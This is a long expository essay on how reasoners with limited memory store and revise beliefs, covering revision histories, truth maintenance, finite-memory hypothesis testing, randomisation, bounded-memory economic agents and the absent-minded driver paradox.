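A reasoner that stores a history of thirty formulas, instead of the billion-level ordering they represent, has to work out the relevant part of that ordering for each query. Liberatore proves in a paper on mixed revisions that the following method gives the right answer for a lexicographic history. The reasoner starts with the newest formula and works back towards the oldest. It keeps each formula that is consistent with those it has already kept, and skips the others. It believes whatever follows from the formulas it has kept.

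The traveller has just heard about the train, so her newest formula is "the train is not running". She keeps "exactly one of the two runs", which is consistent with it, and skips "the train runs", which is not. She concludes that the bus is running. To find out what she would believe if the bus were not running either, she puts "the bus is not running" at the front and goes through the history again. This time she keeps "the train is not running" but skips the two older formulas, and concludes that neither is running.

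Each step is a consistency check, which can be slow by itself. Answering a query is complete for the class Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, meaning that it belongs to the class and no problem in the class is harder. The class contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly with a device that instantly determines whether a logical formula is satisfiable, where each formula may depend on earlier results. A history of 1,000 revisions may therefore require about 1,000 consistency checks, one after another. Answering queries to a natural history is also complete for this class.

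A reasoner that stores levels uses more memory but saves time, because it can read its current beliefs directly from the top formula and needs only one check to find out whether a claim follows from them. A reasoner that stores a lexicographic history can save some time with little extra memory by marking the formulas that survived the last pass, at one bit each, and reusing the marks until new information arrives. Hypothetical questions still require a fresh pass. If all the formulas consist of Horn clauses, each check is quick, and so is the whole pass.

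### Which revisions can a reasoner forget?

A history of revisions grows with every report, so a reasoner with limited memory eventually has to delete part of it. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) determines when deleting the oldest lexicographic revision leaves the ordering unchanged.

The oldest revision only breaks ties between situations that all the later revisions treat alike, so it is redundant when it breaks no ties. This is the case if, for every combination of true and false values for the later formulas, the oldest formula is either true in all the situations that fit the combination or false in all of them.

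With only two revisions, the reasoner can drop the older one only if it is a logical truth, a contradiction, or equivalent to either the newer one or the newer one's negation. The negation case holds even though the two reports conflict. "The train runs" and "the train does not run" divide the situations into the same two groups, so the later report completely reverses the effect of the earlier one.

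Learning something more informative does not make an old report redundant. Suppose the traveller learned "the train runs" and later "the train and the bus both run". The later report entails the earlier one, but she still needs to remember the earlier one, because it gives her a reason to expect the train if the later report turns out to be false. If she instead first learned that both run, and later learned separately that the train runs and that the bus runs, she can forget the first report, because the truth of the other two determines whether it is true.

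A redundant revision stays redundant whatever the reasoner learns later, so the reasoner can safely delete it. But recognising redundancy is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, even for a history of two revisions. With Horn formulas, two revisions can be checked quickly, but the problem is coNP-complete again when the history can have any length. Nobody knows whether it is already hard for three. Liberatore is not very worried about this, since modern SAT solvers can often handle large problems of this kind.

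Preserving the whole ordering is a stricter requirement than preserving present beliefs. A reasoner that needed only its present beliefs could replace its entire history with one formula stating them. This amounts to full meet revision, which treats every situation outside the top level as equally implausible (Liberatore, 2025, *Iterated belief revision*). The replacement saves memory but can change what the reasoner believes after later revisions. If the traveller remembered only that the bus was running and the train was not, and then heard that there was no bus, she would have no opinion about the train. With the full lexicographic history, she would still know that the train was not running.

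### How large is the revised formula?

Reasoners with a fixed revision method might not need to store an ordering. They could store the revised beliefs as a formula each time and discard the old ones. Whether this saves memory depends on how long the new formula has to be.

Suppose thirty towns each have a train and a bus. A reasoner believes that all sixty services are running, then learns that every town has lost at least one. If she gives up as little as possible, she concludes that each town has lost exactly one, which leaves 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations of running services. A formula that listed them all would be enormous, but thirty short clauses of the form "exactly one service runs in this town" describe the same result. A long list of alternatives therefore doesn't prove that revised beliefs need a long formula. A proof must rule out every shorter formula that expresses the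 same beliefs.

In *Size of a revised knowledge base*, Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (1995) studied the length of the shortest formula that expresses the revised beliefs under different methods of revision. For some methods, they proved that this length always stays within a fixed power of the length of the original beliefs and the new information. For others, they proved that no such limit holds unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, beginning with P and NP, and a collapse would mean that all the classes beyond some point are the same. Most computer scientists expect that it does not collapse, but nobody has proved it. They also found that two methods can be equally slow to query but differ in how compactly their results can be written.

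An agent can instead store the old beliefs and the new information side by side. Liberatore and Schaerf found that, for some revision methods, the size of the revised formula can grow faster than any fixed power of the size of this pair. Like a history, the pair saves space by postponing the work of combining the two until somebody asks a question.

### Storing probabilities

A reasoner with credences faces the same exponential growth. To record a probability for every combination of n true-or-false claims, it must store 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the last can be worked out from the rest. For thirty claims, that is 1,073,741,823 numbers, or about 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sixty claims would take more than four billion gigabytes.

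A Bayesian network can be much smaller because each variable's table covers only its parents, the variables with arrows leading directly to it. If a claim has k parents, their values can combine in 2<sup>k</sup> ways. For each combination, the table stores only the probability that the claim is true, since the probability that it is false follows by subtraction. A network of n claims with at most k parents each therefore needs at most n × 2<sup>k</sup> numbers. With thirty claims and at most three parents each, that is at most 240 numbers, or 960 bytes at four bytes per number.

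For example, suppose snow affects whether the train runs, and the train affects whether the bus runs. The network needs five numbers (one for snow, two for the train and two for the bus), while the full joint distribution needs seven. The network saves two numbers by assuming that snow makes no further difference to the bus once we know whether the train is running. If that is false, because the bus also gets stuck in snow, the network's probabilities will be coherent but wrong. The reasoner could add an arrow from snow to the bus, but this would bring the total back to seven. In general, if every claim depends on all the earlier ones, the tables need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−1</sup> = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 numbers.

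Learning can also make a network grow. Suppose snow and strikes are independent, and either can stop the train. Once the traveller learns that the train has stopped, snow and strikes are no longer independent for her, because hearing about a strike would make snow less likely. To forget about the train and store only her new credences about snow and strikes, she would need to connect them with an arrow. She can instead keep the original tables and remember the evidence, but she then has to combine the two at every query, which can be slow.

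Doyle (2010), in *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change*, notes that Bayesian updating does not cover new information that contradicts present beliefs. If the traveller had given a credence of zero to every situation without a train, she could not use conditionalisation to work out what to believe when the train failed to run. A plausibility ordering avoids this problem because it ranks even the situations she rejects, and so determines what she should believe if one of them turns out to be real.

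### Storing reasons

Doyle also objects that theories that rank beliefs by how readily the reasoner would give them up don't explain how one belief comes to be more firmly held than another. The traveller ranks "only the train runs" first for a reason, such as a timetable, but the ordering doesn't record it. A truth maintenance system, which Doyle and others also call a "reason maintenance" system, stores such reasons so that it can withdraw a conclusion when they fail. Doyle described one in 1979.

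In Doyle's system, a reason can have two lists, one of beliefs that must be present and one of beliefs that must be absent. A belief is "In" when at least one of its reasons meets both conditions, and otherwise "Out". The traveller's reason for believing that the train is running might require "the timetable lists a train" to be In and "it is snowing" to be Out. Her reason for expecting to reach Viterbo by ten might be that the train is running. When she hears that it is snowing, the belief about the train goes Out, so the belief about arriving by ten does too. The system can follow the recorded reasons from one belief to the next and ignore beliefs that don't depend on whether it is snowing.

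The system can also repair contradictions. When a belief and its negation are both In, it traces their reasons back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one of those assumptions. But it can do this only after the reasoner has derived the contradiction, so beliefs whose conflict the reasoner has not yet found can stay In indefinitely.

The memory needed to store the reasons for beliefs grows with the number of inferences the reasoner has made, not with the number of possible situations. If 10,000 conclusions have two reasons each, and each reason refers to three other beliefs, the system stores 60,000 references. That is far less than a full ordering of the possible situations would need, but a software agent that runs for years still has to decide which records to delete.

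Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 stores more to save time. With each conclusion it records every minimal set of assumptions sufficient to support it, and it keeps a separate record of the sets that lead to contradictions. For example, the traveller might be able to reach Viterbo if the timetable is right, or if the replacement bus is running. When she drops an assumption, the system doesn't have to derive anything again, because it can ignore the sets that include that assumption. It can also compare what follows from rival assumptions without switching between them. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions. With thirty assumptions, a single conclusion could in principle have 155,117,520 minimal sets, the number of ways to choose fifteen things from thirty.

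People seem to store far fewer reasons than either system. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that they rarely keep track of why they came to believe something. This saves memory but makes conclusions harder to withdraw. If someone forgets that the train was her only reason for expecting to reach Viterbo by ten, she may still expect it after she hears about the snow.

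## How accurate can beliefs be when memory is fixed?

Histories of revisions and stored reasons grow without limit, but many reasoners have limited memory. A cheap sensor may have a few bytes of memory and an endless stream of readings, so it has to compress everything it has observed into one of a fixed number of memory states. As a result, it will sometimes be wrong no matter how long it runs, and for simple problems mathematicians can calculate how often.

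### Two coins and endless tosses

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, solved the case of a finite-state machine that must decide between two hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, with equal probability at the start. The machine receives an endless series of tosses, one at a time. Each of its memory states has a fixed answer, "60" or "40", and the next state can depend on the current state, the latest toss and a random device. The machine's error is the long-run fraction of the time that its answer is wrong.

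A reasoner that could count without limit would find this easy. After 1,000 tosses of the 60 per cent coin, the chance that heads are not in the majority is less than one in a billion. For a machine with S memory states, Hellman and Cover's result implies that the lowest possible error is

1 / (1 + √(γ<sup>S−1</sup>)).

The number γ (gamma) measures how informative a single observation can be. Each possible observation has a ratio, which is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The value of γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. For the coin, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for heads and 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 for tails, so γ is 2.25.

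| Memory states | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.002 |

More tosses can't reduce these errors, because the formula already assumes unlimited data, but more memory reduces them quickly. Sixteen states take only four bits, and 36 states would bring the error below one in a million. Harder problems need more states. If the coin landed heads either 51 or 49 per cent of the time, the best 16-state machine would be wrong 35 per cent of the time, and reducing the error to 0.2 per cent would take about 150 states.

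Hellman and Cover also analyzed cases where one hypothesis is more likely at the start. Suppose the coin has a 0.9 probability of being the 60 per cent one. A machine that always answers "60" has an error of 0.1, and with two or three memory states no rule can do better. With four states, evidence helps, but it lowers the error only to 0.099.

### How the best machine works

The machine that comes closest to the minimum is a saturable counter, whose states form a row. With five states, it works like this:

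1. In the three middle states, the machine moves one state up after heads and one state down after tails.
2. In the top state, which has the answer "60", it stays put after heads, since there is no higher state.
3. After tails in the top state, it moves down only with a small probability, such as 1 in 100, and otherwise stays put.
4. The bottom state, which has the answer "40", works the same way with heads and tails exchanged.

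This machine is so accurate because it rarely leaves its end states. A plain counter, by contrast, always moves down from the top after tails and up from the bottom after heads. With the 60 per cent coin, it spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below. It therefore spends more than half its time in the middle states, which give little indication of which coin is being tossed, and its error is 0.275. When the ends are hard to leave, the machine still spends 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about five, times as long at the right end as at the wrong one, but it spends almost no time in the middle. If it leaves an end with probability 1 in 100, its error is 0.167, and the error approaches the minimum of 0.165 as that probability shrinks.

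This accuracy makes the machine slow to correct itself. At 1 in 100, a five-state machine at the wrong end takes about 400 tosses on average to reach the right end, and at 1 in 10,000 it takes about 40,000. The formula leaves out this delay because it applies to an unlimited number of tosses.

When there are more than two possible observations, the machine changes state only for those that most strongly favour each hypothesis and ignores the rest. A reasoner with more memory could accumulate weaker evidence and benefit from it, but this machine has too few states to use one for a small shift in belief.

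Other ways of using the memory do much worse. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, explain why storing the observations themselves is wasteful. Each extra toss doubles the number of states, although the order of the tosses is irrelevant. It is cheaper to count the heads in a fixed number of tosses, but the machine must also keep track of how many tosses it has seen, so a sample of 100 tosses still takes at least 1,250 states. They also analyse a machine that waits for a long run of heads or a long run of tails and then settles on an answer for good. Long runs are rare, but they strongly favour one coin, and waiting costs nothing if the data are endless. Calculating the errors for the 60 or 40 per cent coin gives these figures:

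| Method | States | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last four tosses | 16 | 0.352 |
| Wait for seven heads or seven tails in a row | 15 | 0.079 |
| Plain counter that always leaves its end states | 16 | 0.038 |
| Saturable counter that rarely leaves its end states | 16 | close to 0.002 |

To prove that no machine can beat the formula, Hellman and Cover divided the share of time a machine spends in each state with the 60 per cent coin by the share it spends there with the 40 per cent coin. When the states are ordered by this ratio, the ratios of neighbouring states differ by at most a factor of γ, because the evidence from a single toss can vary by no more than that. The highest ratio in a five-state machine is therefore at most 2.25<sup>4</sup>, or 25.6, times the lowest.

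Suppose the machine has error e with either coin. The states with the answer "60" have a combined ratio of (1 − e)/e, and the states with the answer "40" have a combined ratio of e/(1 − e). The first ratio is ((1 − e)/e)<sup>2</sup> times the second, and this factor cannot exceed 25.6. So (1 − e)/e is at most 5.06, and e is at least 0.165.

### What a random device saves

The saturable counter needs a random device to decide when to leave its end states. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, argues that an agent with a finite memory gains from such a device, even if it can work out the best course of action without effort. He accepts the argument from Bayesian decision theory that an agent with unlimited memory gains nothing from one, because a random mixture of options is worth the average of their values, which can't be more than the value of the best option. For example, if running a stop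 sign is worth 6 to a driver and stopping is worth 4, then tossing a coin to decide is worth only 5.

An invented example shows how large the gain can be. An inspector checks items from a production line to decide whether the factory is good, with one defective item in a million, or bad, with one in a hundred. A two-state machine can do this by switching to "bad" after any defective item and, when in that state, back to "good" with probability 1 in 10,000 after each sound item. It is in the right state 99 per cent of the time in either factory, because a defective item is about a hundred times as likely as a switch back to "good" in a bad factory, and about a hundredth as likely in a good one.

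A machine with ten states and no random device fails at the same task. After nine sound items in a row, it must have begun to repeat its states, and its current state no longer shows whether there was ever a defective item. In a bad factory, it can output "bad" for nine items after each defective one, but defective items are about a hundred apart, so it is wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. The two-state machine needs no counter because the 1 in 10,000 chance makes it wait a long time before changing its answer.

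Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that there is no limit to how much memory randomisation can save. However many states a machine without randomness has, on some problems it can hardly beat guessing while a two-state randomised machine is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any single problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory already is. In the factory example, an ordinary counter with 512 states could output "bad" until it had seen 511 sound items in a row. It would be right more than 99 per cent of the time in either factory, using nine bits instead of one.

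So a random device matters most to a reasoner with very little memory, which also can't easily make its own. John von Neumann showed how to get fair coin tosses from a biased coin by tossing it twice, counting heads-tails as one result and tails-heads as the other, and ignoring matching pairs. But producing an event with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 takes thirteen fair tosses in a row, and a machine that generates those tosses from its own data needs memory to keep track of them.

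The Bayesian argument still seems to apply to the machine as a whole, but the machine it produces needs a clock. Every number that the random device will ever produce could be listed in advance. The original machine's performance is an average over all such lists, so some list must do at least as well as the average, and a machine could follow that list with no random device. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) makes clear that such a machine would follow different rules at different times. It would need the clock to know its place in the list.

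### Why a free clock hides memory use

A clock can seem to remove the limit. In 1969, Cover described a four-state machine that follows a timetable and whose error falls to zero. One bit of its memory holds the current guess, and the other records whether the current run is still unbroken. The machine alternates between testing for a run of heads and testing for a run of tails. When a test succeeds, it switches to the matching guess. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

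The tests slowly get longer. Suppose the length goes up by one each time the number of tests doubles, so that the 1,024th test needs ten heads or ten tails in a row. With the 60 per cent coin, the chance of passing that test is 0.006 for heads and 0.0001 for tails. The chances for heads fall slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the chances for tails have a finite sum. The machine will therefore pass the heads test infinitely often and the tails test only finitely often, so after some point it will never be wrong again. Jack Koplowitz later showed that three states are enough.

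These machines must keep track of which test they are on and how far into it they are. After a million tosses, a clock takes 20 bits, and it keeps growing as the machine runs. Cover acknowledged that his timetable has to come from outside the machine if the memory is to be finite. In the 2023 survey, Berg and his colleagues call the results that follow from leaving the clock out of the memory count "absurd", and they consider only machines whose rules never change. This seems right, because a person who consults a calendar is using the calendar's memory as well as her own.

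The count still omits the memory that holds the rules. For a machine with fixed rules, this memory doesn't grow with the data, so it can't be a hidden store of evidence.

### When an adversary chooses the data

Hellman and Cover's coin has the same bias on every toss. Real evidence is less regular, and sometimes a person chooses it to mislead. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) extends the theory to this case. In its model, each hypothesis allows a range of probabilities, and an adversary picks one from that range before every observation. The adversary knows which hypothesis is true and the machine's full history of observations and memory states.

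For example, the first hypothesis might be that the probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9 on each toss, and the second that it is between 0.1 and 0.4. Even with its knowledge of the machine's memory, the adversary can do no better than choose 0.6 every time under the first hypothesis and 0.4 every time under the second. The saturable counter is still the best machine, and the errors are the same as in the table for the ordinary coin.

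In other problems, no single observation is good evidence against everything the adversary might do. Managoli and Prabhakaran's machine then gives each observation two weights, which set the probabilities of moving up and down. They proved that this machine does at least as well as the best possible machine with one fewer state, and that the error falls with the number of states at the same rate as it would if the adversary picked the two most confusable probabilities and kept to them.

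This is reassuring, but the measure is an average over an infinitely long run. An adversary who needed the machine to be wrong on only one particular day could exploit how slowly it leaves the wrong end.

### An agent that must eventually act

The economist Andrea Wilson studied an agent that can't wait for ever, in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014). The agent receives signals about which of two conditions the world is in. After each signal, there is a small fixed chance that the stream will end, and the agent then has to choose between two actions whose payoffs depend on the truth. It has a fixed number of memory states, and it chooses in advance how to move between them and what to do in each, so as to get the highest expected payoff. (In other economic models, the agent can buy more memory states at a price.)

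Suppose a three-state version of this agent starts in the middle state and watches the 60 or 40 per cent coin. After each toss, there is a 1 per cent chance that it has to say which coin it is. If it is in the middle state at that point, it guesses. If it leaves an end state too readily, it forgets its evidence, but if it leaves too rarely, it may not correct a bad start in time.

| Probability of leaving an end state after contrary evidence | Error when the tosses stop |
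|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 |
| 0.13 | 0.330 |
| 0.01 | 0.369 |

The best probability is about 0.13. If the tosses stopped sooner on average, the agent should be readier to move.

Wilson showed that the best rule ignores weak evidence once the agent reaches an extreme state. She also showed that the order of the evidence affects what the agent ends up believing, so two agents who follow the same rule and see the same facts in a different order can disagree. For example, if the three-state agent sees heads and then tails, the heads moves it to the top state, and it stays there after the tails 87 per cent of the time. If it sees tails and then heads, it moves to the bottom state and usually stays there. For a reasoner with a perfect memory, the two tosses would cancel out in either order.

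People who behaved like this would seem to give too much weight to first impressions and dismiss evidence against what they already believe. Wilson's result shows that both habits can come from making the best use of a small memory, but it doesn't establish that this is their cause in people, since someone with plenty of memory who reasoned badly might behave the same way.

A rule chosen in advance is useful only if the agent will follow it, so Wilson asks whether the agent would want to depart from its rule later. She treats the agent as a series of players, one for each memory state in each period. A player knows the rule, its own memory state and the latest signal, but not the history or the date. All the players want the same thing, and the rule already gives them the highest payoff that any rule can. A departure by one player would only produce another rule, so no player can do better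 by departing alone.

In the three-state example, an agent in the top state can work out from its own rule that the coin is the 60 per cent one with probability 0.68. After tails, this falls to 0.59. Staying is still consistent with the agent's beliefs, since it thinks the top state's answer is more likely to be right. Leaving 13 per cent of the time is also consistent with them, because at this optimal probability, staying and leaving have the same expected payoff.

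This reasoning covers only a single departure. An agent that forgets might reach the same state many times, and if it changes its mind there once, it will presumably do so every time.

### Recalling a random sample

Wilson's agent stores very little and uses it perfectly. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026) instead assume an agent that stores every experience but can recall only a few at a time, and doesn't realise that it has forgotten anything. They cite psychological evidence that retrieval limits people's memory more than storage does.

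In the model, once an agent has had more than k experiences, it recalls each one independently with probability k/t, where t is the number of experiences it has had, so it recalls k on average. It updates its prior beliefs as though the recalled experiences were its only ones, takes the action that looks best, and draws a fresh sample of experiences next time.

Suppose an agent recalls five tosses of the coin on average. After thousands of tosses of the 60 per cent coin, a reasoner with a perfect memory would be practically certain which coin it was, but an agent that happens to recall three heads and two tails has a credence of only 0.6 that it is the 60 per cent coin. If the agent always names the coin that its recalled tosses favour, and guesses when they are evenly split, it is wrong about 33 per cent of the time, however many tosses there are. Hellman and Cover's five-state machine could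 get below 17 per cent, although it stores less than three bits. The agent stores far more evidence, but its recall was not designed for this problem, as the machine's saturable counter was.

The two models also differ in how the order of experiences affects beliefs. In the basic version of random recall, every experience is equally likely to come to mind, so order has no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues get order effects only in an extension of the model, where the agent is more likely to recall an experience if it happened or came to mind in the previous period. This extension favours recent evidence, whereas Wilson's agent can favour early evidence.

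Random recall also makes behaviour erratic. Someone who has mostly enjoyed the gym may recall two bad visits one morning and stay at home, then recall two good ones the next day and go, even though her tastes haven't changed. The model predicts that people will neglect rare events they know about only from experience. If an event happens one time in a hundred and a person recalls ten occasions on average, it will be missing from her sample about 90 per cent of the time.

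An agent's actions also determine which experiences it can recall later. Fudenberg and his colleagues prove that if the long-run frequencies of an agent's actions settle down, they must reproduce themselves. For instance, if someone goes to the gym on 30 per cent of days, sampling from the resulting experiences must lead her to go on 30 per cent of days. As k grows, these frequencies approach those of agents with perfect memories. An agent that recalled 100 tosses on average would name the wrong coin only about 2 per cent of the time.

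### When more data can replace memory

Once a machine has reached its minimum error on the coin problem, more data can't make up for its limited memory. In other problems more data can, though the amount needed is sometimes impractically large.

Suppose a lamp is wired to some of 1,000 switches and lights up when an odd number of the wired switches are on. A learner repeatedly sees the switches in random positions and whether the lamp is lit, and has to find out which switches are wired to it. Computer scientists call this learning a parity. Each observation is an equation with 1,000 unknowns, so a learner that stores a little over 1,000 observations can almost certainly solve the equations by elimination. Storing them takes about a million bits of memory, or 125 kilobytes.

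A learner with little more than 1,000 bits of memory could wait until it saw one particular switch on and all the others off, record whether the lamp was lit, and then do the same for each of the other switches. Each such observation has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, so this would take far too long to be practical. Even with 30 switches, it would take about 32 billion observations.

Ran Raz proved that there is no good compromise between these two methods, as Berg and colleagues report in their survey. For a lamp with d switches, any learner that uses less than d<sup>2</sup>/25 bits of memory needs at least 2<sup>d/25</sup> observations. With 1,000 switches, a learner with less than 5 kilobytes needs more than a trillion observations, while one with 125 kilobytes needs about a thousand. The theorem holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and a clock that doesn't count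 toward its memory.

In a simplified form of the proof, each memory state represents a set of equations that the learner has confirmed. The learner has to confirm many equations to get close to the answer. But a random stream of observations is extremely unlikely to confirm any particular large set, so the learner needs an enormous number of such states to have a fair chance of reaching one.

Raz later proved that many other learning problems have the same sharp threshold. The bounds are less informative for small problems. With 30 switches, the theorem implies only that a learner with less than 36 bits of memory needs at least three observations. In the survey, Berg and his colleagues write that they know of no non-trivial problem for which mathematicians have worked out how much data a learner needs at every memory size.

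More data also can't replace the memory needed to store the answer. For example, a learner might have to remember how twenty unrelated lamps are wired, each with 1,000 switches. Once the observations stop, it needs 20,000 bits of memory, however many observations it has seen.

### Planning with a compressed belief state

Most agents have to keep track of a world that changes, unlike the coin and the lamp. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the hidden condition of the world changes from step to step with known probabilities and the agent observes it imperfectly. An agent with enough memory can maintain a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden conditions given everything it has observed so far.

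For example, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a pump has failed, and that a working pump fails with probability 0.01 each hour. An hour later, before she looks at anything, her credence should be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109. She then sees a low pressure reading, which has probability 0.8 if the pump has failed and 0.2 if it is working. Her credence rises to 0.109 × 0.8 divided by (0.109 × 0.8 + 0.891 × 0.2), which is about 0.33. She can now forget the reading, because this one number contains everything in her past observations that bears on the pump's present condition.

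However, a probability can take infinitely many values, and a large plant may have thousands of parts whose failures are connected. Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, ask which part of the belief state is worth keeping when the agent can't keep all of it. They consider agents whose actions have costs but don't affect the world, such as someone betting on a horse race. They limit how much information the agent can carry from one memory state to the next and how much it can take in from each observation. The agent then looks for the memory-update rule that gives the lowest average cost within both limits. The engineer might need to remember only whether her credence is high enough to call a mechanic.

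The two limits interact because an observation may repeat something the agent already remembers. The agent can then keep that fact in memory and use its senses for something else, or drop the fact and observe it again, as someone with a window can look outside instead of remembering whether it is raining.

Fox and Tishby give an algorithm that finds the best update rule for a single step. Finding the best sequence of rules is much harder because the rules depend on each other. Remembering a detail today is pointless if tomorrow's rule will discard it, and tomorrow's rule can't use a detail that today's rule has dropped. A sequence can therefore be much worse than another even when changing any one of its rules wouldn't improve it. Their algorithm for the whole sequence is guaranteed only to find a sequence that no single rule change can improve. The limits are also averages, measured in bits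 of information per step, so they don't translate directly into a number of memory states.

Another approach fixes the number of memory states and searches for a good finite-state machine of that size, without ever computing a belief state. Each memory state still corresponds to a distribution over the hidden conditions (how likely each condition is when the machine is in that state), but the machine doesn't have to store it.

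A huge number of possible belief states doesn't prove that an agent needs a huge memory. Suppose an agent tracks only which hidden conditions are still possible and ignores their probabilities. With N conditions, there are 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 sets it might arrive at, which is more than a billion for N = 30. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026), a paper on checking the actions that AI agents propose, proves that in some problems every one of these sets can occur. It adds that the number of sets is not a lower bound on the memory a controller needs. If the same action were safe in all thirty conditions, for example, the agent could always take it and would need only one memory state.

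## Does forgetting make an agent's plans inconsistent?

Wilson's agent had no reason to break its rule on a single occasion, but an agent that forgets may face the same choice again without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that such an agent can come to reject its own best plan, even though its goals haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

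They study imperfect recall, in which an agent has forgotten something it once knew or did. Their main example involves absentmindedness, an extreme form in which the agent can't tell whether it has already been in the situation it now faces.

### The absent-minded driver

A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. The motorway has two exits that look alike. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). When he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, and he can't keep a record.

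If the driver can't randomise, he can only plan to exit or plan to continue. Planning to exit means leaving at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, so his best plan is to continue, for a payoff of 1. But suppose he reaches an exit. Since he meant to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, and leaving seems to be worth the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. But if he acts on this, he would have done the same at the first exit, so this must be the first exit, and leaving is a mistake. If he therefore goes back to planning to continue, leaving seems better again.

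A random device helps him, as it helped the small machines that had to identify a coin. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p<sup>2</sup>. His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p<sup>2</sup> = 4p − 3p<sup>2</sup>.

His expected payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so he should continue with probability p = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Over nine trips, he ends up on average in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and at the motel four times.

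Now suppose he is at an exit and wonders which one it is. In those nine trips he reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times. Nine of his fifteen visits are to the first exit, so he gives probability 3/5 to being there.

He might assume that a new choice will also apply at the next exit, if there is one. Let q be his new probability of continuing. The choice is worth 4q − 3q<sup>2</sup> if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3q if he is at the second. The average of these, weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, reaches its maximum of 1.8 at q = 1/3. Keeping to the plan is worth only 1.6, so he now wants to abandon it.

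Alternatively, he might hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at the planned 2/3 chance of continuing. Leaving now is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, or 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, because he will then have a 2/3 chance of the motel and a 1/3 chance of home, and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change the plan.

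### What can the driver decide at an exit?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept only the calculation that holds the other exit fixed, and deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other. He knows that he will reason in the same way at both exits, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the puzzle to how the problem is modelled, and argues that a single decision point should not represent two moments on the same journey. He treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first.

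In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their 1997 reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein call Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumptions plausible but not compelling. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also point out that Gilboa's two agents have an option the driver lacks. If one always exits and the other always continues, their expected payoff is 2, which no plan can give a single driver who cannot tell the exits apart.

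The objection about identical circumstances is a good one, but it also counts against the calculation that led the driver to 1/3. That calculation used the old plan to get a 3/5 probability that he is at the first exit. If he switches to 1/3 whenever he reaches an exit, he would have switched at the first one too, and the probability that he is there now is 3/4. With that belief his best choice is 1/2, which changes the belief again. The revisions converge to a probability of 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only plan the driver would never want to replace if he assumes that his new choice will last. Yet it earns only 1.19 per trip on average, less than the plan he made in the bar.

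Milano and Perea (2023) reach yet another answer in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They divide each trip into two periods, so nine trips contain eighteen periods. In three of those periods the driver is already in the disastrous area, and seeing an exit rules them out. Milano and Perea conclude that reaching an exit gives him new information, although he was sure to reach one. They apply his choice at both exits and adjust his belief about where he is to match that choice. He then does best to continue with probability √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

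These answers differ partly because some count a trip twice. The driver's plan is worth 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at an exit, because trips that get past the first exit include two visits, and those are the trips that end well. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that, before leaving, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the journey, but would refuse it once he was on the road. If he instead counts each trip once and assumes that his choice governs both exits, he gets the original formula and plan.

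| What his choice governs | How he weighs the possibilities | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only | By visits, under the plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Later exits too | By visits, under the old plan | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Later exits too | By visits, revised until stable | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Both exits | By visits, adjusted to each choice | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Both exits | By trips | 2/3 | 1.33 |

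The last column assumes that he acts the same way at both exits. The plan passes the test in two rows. One combines counting by visits with causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its present act causes. The other combines counting by trips with evidential decision theory, in which the agent also treats its present act as evidence of what it does in the same situation at other times. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that, with either combination, the plan that is best in advance passes the test in every problem of this kind.

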